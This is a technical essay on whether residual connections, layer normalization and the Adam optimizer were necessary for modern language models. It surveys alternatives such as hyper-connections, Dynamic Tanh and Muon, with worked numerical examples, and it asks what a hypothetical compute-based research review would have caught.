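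Residual connections let part of the signal skip every attention layer, so the differences between tokens can survive. The small networks between attention layers slow the loss of these differences, but layer normalization does nothing to prevent it. Dong and colleagues' proof of this loss is stronger than their proof that residual connections prevent it. They showed that some parameter settings preserve the differences when the connections are present, but not that training finds those settings. They also removed the connections from three trained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and the outputs for different tokens quickly became nearly identical. They did not retrain the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a transformer could learn without the connections from the start.

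Attention seems to be unusually dependent on residual connections. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues reported in *Always Skip Attention* (October 2025) that attention layers in image transformers fail to train at all without them. The other parts of those models still worked without them, though less well, as did older convolutional networks of the kind Kaiming He's group used. The 110-layer plain network is an exception, presumably because of its depth. If the pattern is right, residual connections became more necessary after publication, when researchers adopted the transformer, which did not exist in 2015.

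Even transformers don't strictly need residual connections, though, at least at moderate depth. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), Bobby He, James Martens and their co-authors were the first to train deep transformers with neither residual connections nor normalization. They used special starting values and a modified attention layer, which together keep tokens distinct as the signal passes through the network. On two text datasets, these networks reached the same training loss as standard transformers but needed about five times as many steps. If each step takes the same compute, the standard design has a compute-equivalent gain of about five, or one year of growth in frontier training compute at Epoch AI's rate. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) reports that removing only the residual connection around attention also slows training, and looks for ways to recover the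 lost speed.

The penalty for omitting residual connections has since shrunk. The method in *Cutting the Skip*, a 2026 conference paper, recovers much of their benefit by choosing suitable starting values, but it worked poorly beyond about 12 layers. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues reached 24 layers in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (May 2026) by adding a more elaborate optimizer, KL Shampoo, and a depth-dependent adjustment to attention. They trained every model for 50,000 steps and tested it on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

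The average accuracy was 0.435 without residual connections and 0.452 with them, when both models used the same optimizer. Random guessing would score about 0.35 on these benchmarks, so the model without the connections beat guessing by roughly a sixth less than the other did. It also ran at 1.70 training steps per second, compared with 4.77 for a standard model trained with AdamW. Most of that slowdown comes from the optimizer. When trained with Muon instead, the model without the connections ran at 4.60 steps per second but ended with a higher loss. Ji and colleagues found that such models become harder to train with AdamW as they get deeper, so dropping residual connections may also mean dropping the Adam family. They list greater depth and size as open problems, and nobody appears to have trained a frontier-sized model without residual connections.

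Researchers have two main reasons for trying to remove residual connections. One is a concern, set out in *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026), that the connections bias models away from using their full depth. The other is to make models easier to compress. Developers often round a model's numbers to fewer bits to save memory and communication, but this works badly when a few values are far larger than the rest. Ji and colleagues found that such outliers build up in networks with residual connections, because the added path carries extreme values forward, while ordinary layers average them away. When weights were rounded to 8 bits and the values passing between layers to 6, the model without residual connections still scored 0.414, while the standard models fell to 0.38 or lower, close to guessing.

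### Changes to the path since 2024

Most developers have kept the connection and some have tried to improve it. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, observe that its basic form has stayed the same for a decade. The main challenger is the hyper-connection, which other researchers proposed in 2024. It replaces the single path with several parallel streams, typically four, and learns how to mix them:

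$$X_{l+1} = H^{res}_l X_l + (H^{post}_l)^\top F(H^{pre}_l X_l)$$

Here *X* holds all the streams. One learned set of weights, *H^pre*, combines the streams into a single input for the layer, and another, *H^post*, distributes the layer's output among them. The matrix *H^res* mixes the streams directly. In DeepSeek's tests, the direct mixing accounted for most of the improvement in loss.

But the mixing brought back the problem that Kaiming He's group had identified in 2016. The mixing matrices multiply together over many layers, and nothing keeps their product near 1. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues measured peaks at which the streams could amplify a signal 3,000-fold. The loss jumped at around step 12,000.

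Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) fix this by restricting each mixing matrix to non-negative entries in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 80% of its own value and takes 20% of the other's. They become 8.4 and 3.6, and the total is still 12. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the total stays constant through any number of layers. The method enforces the restriction by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. With four streams, mHC takes 6.7% more training time than ordinary residual connections.

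The same example shows a drawback. The difference between the two streams fell from 8 to 4.8, and it would keep shrinking by 40% per layer until the streams were nearly identical. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) argues that models avoid this loss by hardly mixing the streams. In a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters, the mixing matrices stayed very close to the identity after training, which would make the design behave much like an ordinary residual connection. The paper proposes a looser constraint that limits amplification without forcing the streams together. The tested model was small, and larger models may mix more.

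Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* reported a further problem in August 2026. It describes a 53-layer language model with 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active for each token, that uses a modified mHC. In the original mHC, a multiplier of up to 2 scales each layer's output before the network adds it to the streams. Values above 1 repeatedly amplified the outputs as they passed through the blocks, and large outliers accumulated. The company kept the original setting for early training, then gradually lowered the maximum from 2 to 1, which limited the outliers without clipping any values.

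Motif Technologies linked the problem to the model's size and depth. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the run on 12.5 trillion tokens used about 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft. A reviewer looking at small experiments might never have seen the fault, which can be repaired by changing one number.

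## Layer normalization

Residual connections work only if something keeps the learned part of each block from growing too large. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues used batch normalization for this, a method then less than a year old. Layer normalization was first developed to bring the same benefit to networks where batch normalization worked badly.

### Batch normalization and its limits

Every update to the early layers of a network changes the numbers that later layers receive, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, blamed this effect for slow training and proposed rescaling the numbers inside the network at every step. Their method works on one unit at a time, a unit being one position in a layer's list of numbers. It takes the values of that unit across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard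 deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β, so it can undo the rescaling if the original values work better.

An image classifier with batch normalization reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps, partly because it tolerated much higher learning rates. Many later researchers attribute the method's success to a smoother loss instead of the cause originally proposed, a view that *SeeDNorm* (2025) repeats.

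The weakness of batch normalization is that each example's output depends on the rest of the batch. With a batch of two examples, the formula turns any two different values into +1 and −1. With a single example it always gives 0, so *Normalization Propagation* (2016) calls the method inapplicable at that size. Developers of very large models often have to use small batches on each processor because only a few examples fit in memory. The network also computes its outputs differently after training, using averages from the training data in place of batch statistics.

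Batch normalization was also difficult to use in recurrent networks. They apply the same layer at every step of a sequence, but the typical values at step 1 can differ from those at step 50. Batch normalization therefore seems to need separate statistics for each step, and it has none for the later steps of a sentence longer than any in the training data.

*Batch Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks* (Laurent, Pereyra and colleagues, 2015) found that normalizing the connection from one step to the next did not help. Normalizing only the incoming data sped up training, but the networks overfitted. The perplexity of the largest language model (a measure of how badly it predicts text) fell from 49.3 to 35.0 on the training text but rose from 81.8 to 97.4 on new text.

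Several groups were working on the problem by early 2016. In *Recurrent Batch Normalization*, Cooijmans, Ballas and colleagues (2016) got the method to work between steps by keeping separate statistics for each step and starting the learned scale at 0.1 instead of 1. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because larger values pushed the network's S-shaped functions into their flat regions, where the gradient nearly vanishes. When the network had to recognize handwritten digits from pixels fed in scrambled order, their method raised accuracy from 90.2% to 95.4%. Diederik Kingma, the co-author of Adam, had proposed weight normalization with Tim Salimans, which rescales the parameters rather than the data. *Normalization Propagation* described another method without batch statistics.

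### The layer normalization formula

Ba and colleagues kept the arithmetic of batch normalization and changed which numbers go into it. They computed the mean and standard deviation over all *H* units of a layer, for a single example:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(a_i - \mu)^2}, \qquad \bar{a}_i = \frac{g_i}{\sigma}(a_i - \mu) + b_i$$

Here *a* with subscript *i* is the value of unit *i* before normalization. The gain *g* and the bias *b* are learned parameters, which normally start at 1 and 0.

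Suppose a layer has three units with the values 2, 4 and 6. Their mean is 4, and the deviations from it are −2, 0 and 2. The average squared deviation is 8/3, so the standard deviation is about 1.63. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the outputs −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If every value is ten times as large, the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is about 16.3, so the outputs are the same.

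The example also shows a drawback, because the next layer receives the same values whether the originals were 2, 4 and 6 or 20, 40 and 60. Ioffe and Szegedy knew of methods that used statistics from a single example, but they rejected the approach in February 2015 because it discards the absolute scale of the values. Their objection was reasonable, and it was the main obstacle to moving from batch normalization to layer normalization, which arrived seventeen months later.

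Removing the scale makes training more stable. A recurrent network that makes its values 10% larger at every step would multiply them almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps, but layer normalization prevents this by resetting the scale each time. It also lowers the effective learning rate as the weights grow. If all the weights feeding a layer double, σ doubles too and the output stays the same, but an update of a given size changes the direction of the weights only half as much. Ba and colleagues compared this effect to stopping training early.

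### The evidence in 2016

Ba and colleagues tested their main claim, shorter training, on six tasks.

| Task | Model | Result with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures with captions | recurrent text encoder | reached its best version in 60% of the time |
| Answering questions about news articles | LSTM network | faster and more accurate than recurrent batch normalization |
| Representing sentences as numbers | encoder with a 2,400-value state | better on all seven measures after a million steps |
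| Generating images of digits | 256 LSTM units | nearly twice as fast |
| Generating handwriting | three layers of 400 LSTM cells, 3.7 million weights | similar final result, much faster |
| Classifying digits | two layers of 1,000 units, about 1.8 million weights | faster than batch normalization, even with batches of four |

If a step takes the same compute with and without layer normalization, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.7 for the caption result and just under 2 for the digit generator. The improvements in final quality were mostly small. These are useful gains, but the batch normalization paper had claimed a 14-fold one. Ba and colleagues also did not vary model size to see whether the benefit grew, so a reviewer would have had no trend to extrapolate.

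*Layer Normalization* was posted online and apparently never appeared in conference proceedings. A decade later, *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still cited it as a preprint. Batch normalization, by contrast, had appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A review regime that covered only conference submissions would probably have missed layer normalization.

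Other researchers noticed the method, but it did not immediately become a default. Cooijmans and colleagues noted in a later version of their paper that Ba and colleagues had independently developed a method with similar benefits. In *The YouTube-8M Kaggle Competition*, Zou, Xu and colleagues (2017) described a contest to label millions of videos, in which they finished tenth. Their recurrent networks took three or four days to train, and they only thought to try layer normalization a few days before the deadline. To their surprise, a network with it came close to their earlier score after 2.7 passes through the data instead of five. One team's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that a year after publication, capable practitioners could know about the technique and still not think to use it.

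If a research review had suppressed "Layer Normalization", recurrent batch normalization would have given much of the same benefit in the recurrent networks of 2016. It would have been a poorer substitute in the transformer, which replaced those networks.

### Normalization in the transformer

"Attention Is All You Need" used layer normalization throughout the transformer in June 2017, less than a year after the method's publication. Layer normalization rescales each token's list of numbers separately.

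Layer normalization suits text because sentences vary in length. Developers usually pad the shorter sentences in a batch with blanks, so batch normalization would compute its statistics for later positions from fewer real examples. Laurent and colleagues had already run into this problem with speech recordings. Layer normalization computes its statistics from each token alone, so it works the same way whatever the length of the text or the size of the batch, including when a finished model writes one token at a time for a single user.

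The designers of the original transformer placed the normalization after each residual addition (post-norm). Most later developers have moved it inside the residual branch, before the attention layer or the small network (pre-norm):

$$\text{post-norm: } x_{l+1} = \text{LN}(x_l + F(x_l)) \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x_{l+1} = x_l + F(\text{LN}(x_l))$$

Post-norm rescales the skip path, which Kaiming He's group had found should stay clear. If *x* and *F(x)* are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41, and post-norm divides everything by that amount, including what came from earlier layers. Over the 24 such additions in a 12-block transformer, the original input would shrink to about 1/4,000 of its size, and the gradient would shrink just as much on its way back along the same path.

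Pre-norm leaves the residual path unnormalized. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces the change to pre-norm back to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It describes post-norm training as sometimes unstable and in need of careful warmup, which pre-norm models depend on less.

Pre-norm has its own drawback, since nothing on the main path shrinks the sum. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation after 24 additions is 5, so the last layer's contribution is a fifth the size of the total. Byun and colleagues describe this as part of a "curse of depth", in which the deepest layers do little more than pass their input along. One remedy, Peri-LN, normalizes before and after each sublayer. In their tests on a model with a billion parameters, it generated text about 17% more slowly than pre-norm.

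Many developers have also simplified the formula. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced in 2019, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} x_k^2}}$$

For 2, 4 and 6 the root mean square is 4.32, and the outputs are 0.46, 0.93 and 1.39. Multiplying the inputs by ten still leaves the outputs unchanged. Adding 10 to each input changes them, whereas with full layer normalization they would stay the same. LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use RMSNorm, which suggests that controlling the scale was the important part and centering the values was optional.

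### Training without normalization

The usual argument for normalization in transformers is that their values would otherwise grow or shrink exponentially with depth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a factor of 10^30 between the first and last of 128 layers. That assumes growth of about 70% per layer, which carefully chosen starting weights can prevent. Bobby He and his co-authors had already trained transformers without normalization in 2023, though training was slower.

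A stronger challenge came from a group that included Kaiming He. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the inputs and outputs of layer normalization in trained networks. About 99% of the points lay in a region that was nearly a straight line, while the few extreme values bent toward a limit, giving an S-shaped curve. They therefore replaced each normalization layer with tanh, an S-shaped function whose output always lies between −1 and 1, and called the result Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

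$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

The network learns α, β and γ, and DyT transforms each number separately, without computing a mean or a standard deviation. With α at 0.5, the values 2, 4 and 6 become 0.76, 0.96 and 1.00, but 20, 40 and 60 all become 1.00, so the differences between them disappear. DyT preserves such differences only if α has adapted to the typical size of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that α did roughly track the inverse of the inputs' standard deviation during training.

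Researchers trained LLaMA-style language models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, using either DyT or RMSNorm. At every size, the DyT models matched the RMSNorm models' average score on 15 benchmark tasks. Training loss was 0.01 higher with DyT at the two smaller sizes and identical at the two larger ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, DyT cut the time per training step by 8.2%. The time saved could be larger when developers split a model across several chips, because the chips have to exchange messages to compute each normalization.

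However, language models with DyT needed an extra learned multiplier at the input, and Zhu and colleagues tuned the starting value of α for each model size in trial runs of 30 billion tokens. Wider models needed smaller values. DyT also worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in residual image networks.

They also showed that something has to limit the extreme values. When they removed tanh from an image transformer and kept only the learned multiplier, accuracy rose to about 60% and then training diverged. Two methods that rely on careful starting values reached 77.2% and 74.1%, compared with 82.3% for layer normalization. According to *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025), DyT can be derived from RMSNorm. DyT is probably best seen as a close substitute for normalization, and it supports the weakest sense of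 "necessary", in which the technique was one of several that would have worked.

Later tests on smaller models were less favorable to DyT. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) compared DyT with RMSNorm under two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, and Byun and colleagues compared the same two methods at two model sizes. The losses come from different datasets, so they are comparable only within a row.

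| Test | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouzeid, AdamW | 1 billion | 1 billion | 3.88 | 4.20 |
| Abouzeid, Muon | 1 billion | 1 billion | 3.32 | 3.54 |
| Byun and colleagues | 374 million | 7.5 billion | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| Byun and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.88 | 2.89 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 200 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 |
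| Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | 200 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The gap shrinks as training gets longer, perhaps because models with DyT learn slowly at first and then catch up. The setups differ in too many ways to be sure, and Zhu and colleagues tuned DyT more thoroughly. If the pattern is real, a reviewer who relied on short experiments would overestimate how necessary normalization is.

Whether replacing layer normalization with DyT helps also depends on the amount of training data. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained GPT-2-style models for 5,000 steps. With only a million tokens, DyT cut the validation loss of a 64-million-parameter model by 27%, because it kept the model from memorizing. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss by 19%, and it raised the loss of a 3.8-billion-parameter model by 28%. In two of six runs with a LLaMA-style design, the model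 never began learning. Verma worked alone and used far less data per parameter than developers normally would, so the exact figures may not carry over to developers' training runs.

Dynamic erf (Derf), DyT's best-known successor, has a similar limitation. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched many S-shaped functions and chose the error function. Derf beat layer normalization on images, speech and DNA. They tested it on language only in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, where it tied with layer normalization at a loss of 2.94. Derf had a higher training loss than normalization in all ten models they examined, so they attributed its advantage to less overfitting. Reducing overfitting matters less for large language models, which usually see most of their training text only once.

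Abouzeid also found that Derf trailed RMSNorm by more with Muon (0.97) than with AdamW (0.31), because Muon made the weights grow about twice as fast and pushed most values into the flat part of the curve. No run crashed. After 100 steps the gap was only 0.13, so a short trial would have missed most of the problem. Lowering the starting value of α from 0.5 to 0.3 recovered about 80% of the lost performance.

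The Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent (BHyT) of Byun and colleagues measures the size of the input at the first of two places in each block and estimates it at the second. It reached a loss of 2.80 in the billion-parameter test, better than RMSNorm's 2.88, and trained 1.6% faster. But BHyT still rescales each token by its measured size, so the result supports reducing the computation in normalization more than it supports removing normalization.

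Normalization also seems to matter more for training a model than for running it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a GPT-2-sized model trained with layer normalization. Further training gradually replaced all 25 normalization layers with fixed multipliers, and the loss rose by only 0.009.

The normalization layer just before the output may be the hardest to remove. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports that in small models, output values grow rapidly without it unless an extra loss term holds them down. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested models that pass data through the same layers repeatedly. Removing only the final normalization raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.13 and caused 5 to 11 sudden spikes, while models that kept it had none. The largest gradient reached 52 million without it, compared with at most 42 with it.

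All of these tests were much smaller than the training runs of the largest models. The biggest, Zhu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter run, used about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Microsoft AI's model used about 70 times as much and Grok 4 about 6,000 times as much. Zhu and colleagues also trained on only about three tokens per parameter, whereas Byun and colleagues followed the common rule of thumb of 20, so the 70-billion-parameter run may have been too short for late instabilities to appear. Nobody appears to have trained a frontier-sized model without some form of normalization. Under MIRI's draft, even Zhu and colleagues' experiment would have needed advance approval.

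## Adam and the choice of optimizer

Layer normalization divides the values inside a network by their typical size, and Adam does much the same to the gradients. Plain SGD multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so parameters with large gradients take long steps while those with small gradients barely move. Adam moves each parameter by a similar amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

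### The update rule

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, *m*, and a running average of the squared gradient, *v*. When step *t* produces the gradient *g*, Adam updates both:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Kingma and Ba recommended setting β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.999. Each new gradient therefore gets a weight of 0.1 in *m*, and its square gets a weight of 0.001 in *v*, so *v* changes much more slowly.

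Both averages start at zero, so at first they are far too small. Adam corrects for this by dividing each average by the total weight that real gradients have contributed so far. It then takes the step:

$$\hat{m}_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat{v}_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon}$$

The learning rate η is 0.001 by default, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. With this learning rate, the size of the first step is about 0.001 whether the gradient is 0.1 or 100.

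| | Gradient 0.1 | Gradient 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | 0.01 | 10 |
| *v* | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Corrected *m* | 0.1 | 100 |
| Corrected *v* | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Adam's step | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| SGD's step at the same learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

If one parameter's gradient is a thousand times as large as another's, Adam still moves both parameters by the learning rate, because the size of the gradient cancels out. With SGD, the first parameter's step would be a thousand times as long as the second's.

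The size of later steps also depends on whether successive gradients have the same sign. If the first gradient is 1 and the second is −1, the corrected average of the squares is still 1, but the corrected average of the gradients is about −0.05. The parameter therefore moves by only about 5% of the learning rate. Steps shrink when the gradient keeps changing sign, as it tends to do near a minimum.

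Adam rarely changes a parameter by much more than the learning rate in a single step. With the default settings, the largest possible change is about 3.2 times the learning rate, and it occurs when a parameter's gradient has been zero for a long time and then becomes nonzero. Kingma and Ba argued that this limit makes the learning rate easier to choose, because developers often know roughly how far the parameters need to move.

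### Momentum, AdaGrad and RMSProp

Most of Adam came from earlier methods. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with an accumulation of recent ones, which smooths the noise from small batches. AdaGrad (2011) divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients. That sum can only grow, so the steps keep shrinking. If the gradient stays constant, the 10,000th step is a hundredth as long as the first.

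RMSProp (2012) replaces AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients with a running average, so old gradients fade and the steps do not shrink toward zero. Adam adds momentum and corrects for the bias caused by starting its running averages at zero. Kingma and Ba acknowledged that without this correction Adam is a version of RMSProp with momentum, which Alex Graves had already used in 2013.

The correction matters most at the start. Without it, the first step in the table would be 3.2 times as long, or ten times as long with β₂ at 0.9999. Kingma and Ba trained a small image-generating network across a wide range of settings and found training without the correction unstable when β₂ was close to 1, especially in the first few passes through the data. Adam did at least as well as RMSProp at every setting.

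If a research review had suppressed the Adam paper, researchers would still have had nearly all of the method. A review that covered only papers might have missed RMSProp, which Tieleman and Hinton presented in a lecture for an online course.

### The evidence in 2014

Kingma and Ba described Adam as simple, light on memory and easy to tune. They compared it with other optimizers after searching densely for each one's best settings, and Adam's improvements were mostly modest. On handwritten digits, a linear classifier learned about as fast with Adam as with SGD plus momentum. Adam did much better than SGD on movie reviews. Each review contains only a few of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary, so most gradients are zero. Adam matched AdaGrad, which was designed for such data.

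Adam also learned faster than its rivals in a network with two layers of 1,000 units. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, however, it was only marginally better than SGD with momentum. Kingma and Ba noticed that the average of the squared gradients had shrunk almost to nothing after a few passes through the data, so ε largely determined the step sizes and Adam's main feature contributed little. SGD could train every network in the paper, so none of the experiments showed what Adam would do where SGD failed.

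The claim about memory was fair in 2014. One competitor, the Sum-of-Functions Optimizer, needed memory in proportion to the number of batches in the training set, and each of its steps took 5 to 10 times as long. Adam needs only two extra numbers per parameter, but these take up a lot of memory now that models are much larger. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, estimates that the two averages take about 8 gigabytes for a billion parameters, twice as much as the parameters themselves at the same precision. For a trillion parameters that would be 8 terabytes, spread across many chips.

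The claim about tuning has held up better. In 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, searched for the best settings for language models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. The learning rates it found for Adam's modern version were between 0.00083 and 0.00095, close to the 2014 default of 0.001.

### Criticism and repair

Adam's reputation was mixed for several years. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) argued that practitioners should reconsider optimizers that adapt the step for each parameter. They built a simple classification problem that SGD solves perfectly on new examples, while Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp get almost half wrong, hardly better than guessing. On several leading networks of the time, the adaptive methods also did worse than SGD on new data, often by a significant margin, even when they did better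 on the training data.

Six months later, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, traced part of the problem to a mistake in how people combined Adam with weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages overfitting. With SGD, adding a penalty on large weights to the loss has the same effect, so most software did that for Adam too. But Adam divides the whole gradient by its typical size, including the part that comes from the penalty. If two weights are both 1, but one usually has a gradient of 0.1 and the other a gradient of 10, the second decays about a hundred times more slowly.

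Their version, AdamW, applies the decay separately. If λ sets its strength, the update becomes

$$w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon}$$

Both weights in the example now decay at the same rate. This change let Adam compete with SGD plus momentum on image classification, where Adam had usually done worse. Ranganath still describes AdamW as the reference optimizer for language models.

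Kingma and Ba also claimed to prove that on convex problems, whose loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in, Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed parameters. Reddi and colleagues (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that the proof was wrong and gave simple problems on which Adam does not converge. The proof had in effect assumed that a parameter's step size never grows, but it can grow when *v* falls as old gradients fade.

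An exaggerated example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a parameter's gradients repeat the pattern 3, −1, −1. They add up to 1, so the parameter should go down. If *v* had almost no memory, Adam would divide each gradient by its own size and take one step down and two equal steps up, leaving the parameter higher. The repaired version, AMSGrad, uses the largest value *v* has reached so far in place of the current one. It would take one full step down and two steps up of a third the size, leaving the parameter lower.

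Few people switched from Adam to AMSGrad. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) points out and repairs a flaw in AMSGrad's own proof. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) describes later work showing that Adam does converge if its settings suit the problem, and observes that people still seem to use it more than AMSGrad. A reviewer who had caught the error in Adam's proof in 2014 would have learned almost nothing about how useful Adam would be.

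Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, write that Adam's standing changed around 2018. Until then, researchers used it occasionally, mostly for speed runs and quick comparisons, because SGD with momentum gave better accuracy on unseen data. Transformer language models needed Adam from the start, and overfitting is a smaller concern for them. In 2025, the Adam paper won the test-of-time award from ICLR, the conference that had published it ten years earlier.

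### Training language models without Adam

Some researchers reported in 2020 that SGD could not train transformer language models at all. That would make Adam, or a similar optimizer, strictly necessary, and several groups have tried to explain why.

An early explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD was gradient noise. Gradients in transformers vary a great deal from batch to batch and are occasionally extreme, and Adam might handle the extremes better. Kunstner and colleagues tested this in 2023 by computing the gradient over the whole training set, which removes the noise. Adam still outperformed SGD, and its advantage grew as the noise fell.

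The same group then proposed that rare words caused the gap between Adam and SGD. A few tokens make up most of any text, and SGD learns the rare ones slowly because they contribute little to the gradient. The gap also appeared on other data when some categories were much more common than others, and it vanished when the data were balanced.

Zhang and colleagues, however, found that Adam also beats SGD by a wide margin in image transformers, and attributed the gap to the architecture. They argued that the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes) differs greatly between parts of a transformer. If the curvature is 100 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, SGD diverges on the first unless the learning rate is below 0.02. At that rate, it needs about 3,500 steps to halve the second parameter's distance from its best value. Adam avoids most of this problem because its steps do not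 depend on the size of the slope.

Srećković and colleagues instead looked for conditions in which SGD works. They trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using three batch sizes and tuning the learning rate and momentum for both Adam and SGD. Adam did about equally well at every batch size. SGD matched it with the smallest batches and fell further behind as the batches grew.

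SGD also did better than Adam in larger models, both with 410 million parameters and 8 sequences per batch and with a billion parameters and 16 sequences per batch. The billion-parameter run took 850,000 steps and five days on one GPU. SGD needed high momentum, and with large batches it diverged unless the researchers also capped the size of the gradient. None of the runs used weight decay, which would matter in a longer run.

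These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier explanations. Rare tokens are as rare in small batches, yet SGD learned them without trouble there. Small batches also have noisier gradients, so SGD should have done worse with them if noise were the problem. Differences in curvature widened the gap between Adam and SGD in a simplified model of the problem, but Adam gained from larger batches even when the curvature was uniform.

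Srećković and colleagues next combined the direction of one optimizer's updates with the length of the other's. With large batches, each combination worked about as well as the optimizer that supplied the direction. Capping the largest tenth of SGD's update values narrowed SGD's gap with Adam, and the capped values were most common in the parameters of the normalization layers. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues closed most of the gap by adapting the step sizes only in the normalization layers and the final layer. Transformers may therefore not need Adam's adaptive step sizes in every layer.

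Srećković and colleagues favor an explanation based on how Adam and SGD use larger batches. They analyze a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by a fixed amount. Suppose the true gradient is a tenth as large as the noise in a single example. With one example per batch, the sign is right about 54% of the time, so the average progress is 8% of a full step. With 100 examples, the sign is right about 84% of the time, and the average progress rises to 68%. A larger batch makes SGD's steps less noisy but doesn't change its average step. The argument assumes a simple form of noise and covers only the simpler method, not Adam itself, but it fits the experiments better than the rival theories do.

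In their words, SGD's "**critical batch size** is close to 1", meaning that larger batches barely speed up its progress per step. That is a serious handicap for a large developer, because big batches let thousands of chips work on one model at once. The billion-parameter SGD run processed about 16,000 tokens per step. At that rate, the 30-trillion-token run in Microsoft AI's report would have needed nearly two billion sequential steps, whereas the company used a little over 200,000. Even at ten steps a second, that would take about six years.

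SGD can therefore train language models, at least up to a billion parameters, and with small batches it needs no more tokens than Adam. Adam mainly saves time. A compute-equivalent gain that counts only operations would leave out this saving. It would also vary with the batch size, whether or not the gap between SGD and Adam grows with the size of the run.

### Muon

The leading alternative to Adam is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Adam treats a layer's weights as a long list of separate numbers, whereas Muon treats them as a matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and those amounts are its singular values. Muon accumulates gradients into a matrix *M*, as momentum does, then keeps the directions and sets all the singular values to about 1:

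$$M = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad O = U V^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, O$$

Here Σ holds the singular values, and *U* and *V* hold the directions. Suppose the accumulated gradient is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix multiplies an input with two equal entries by 1.8 and an input with two opposite entries by 0.2. Adam's first step would make all four numbers the same size, giving an update that multiplies the first kind of input by 2 and the second by 0. Muon's update is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives both directions the same weight. This is meant to stop a few dominant directions from taking over the learning.

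Computing the singular values exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales *M* down and then repeats a short series of matrix multiplications, usually five times. Each round keeps the directions and replaces every singular value *s* with

$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

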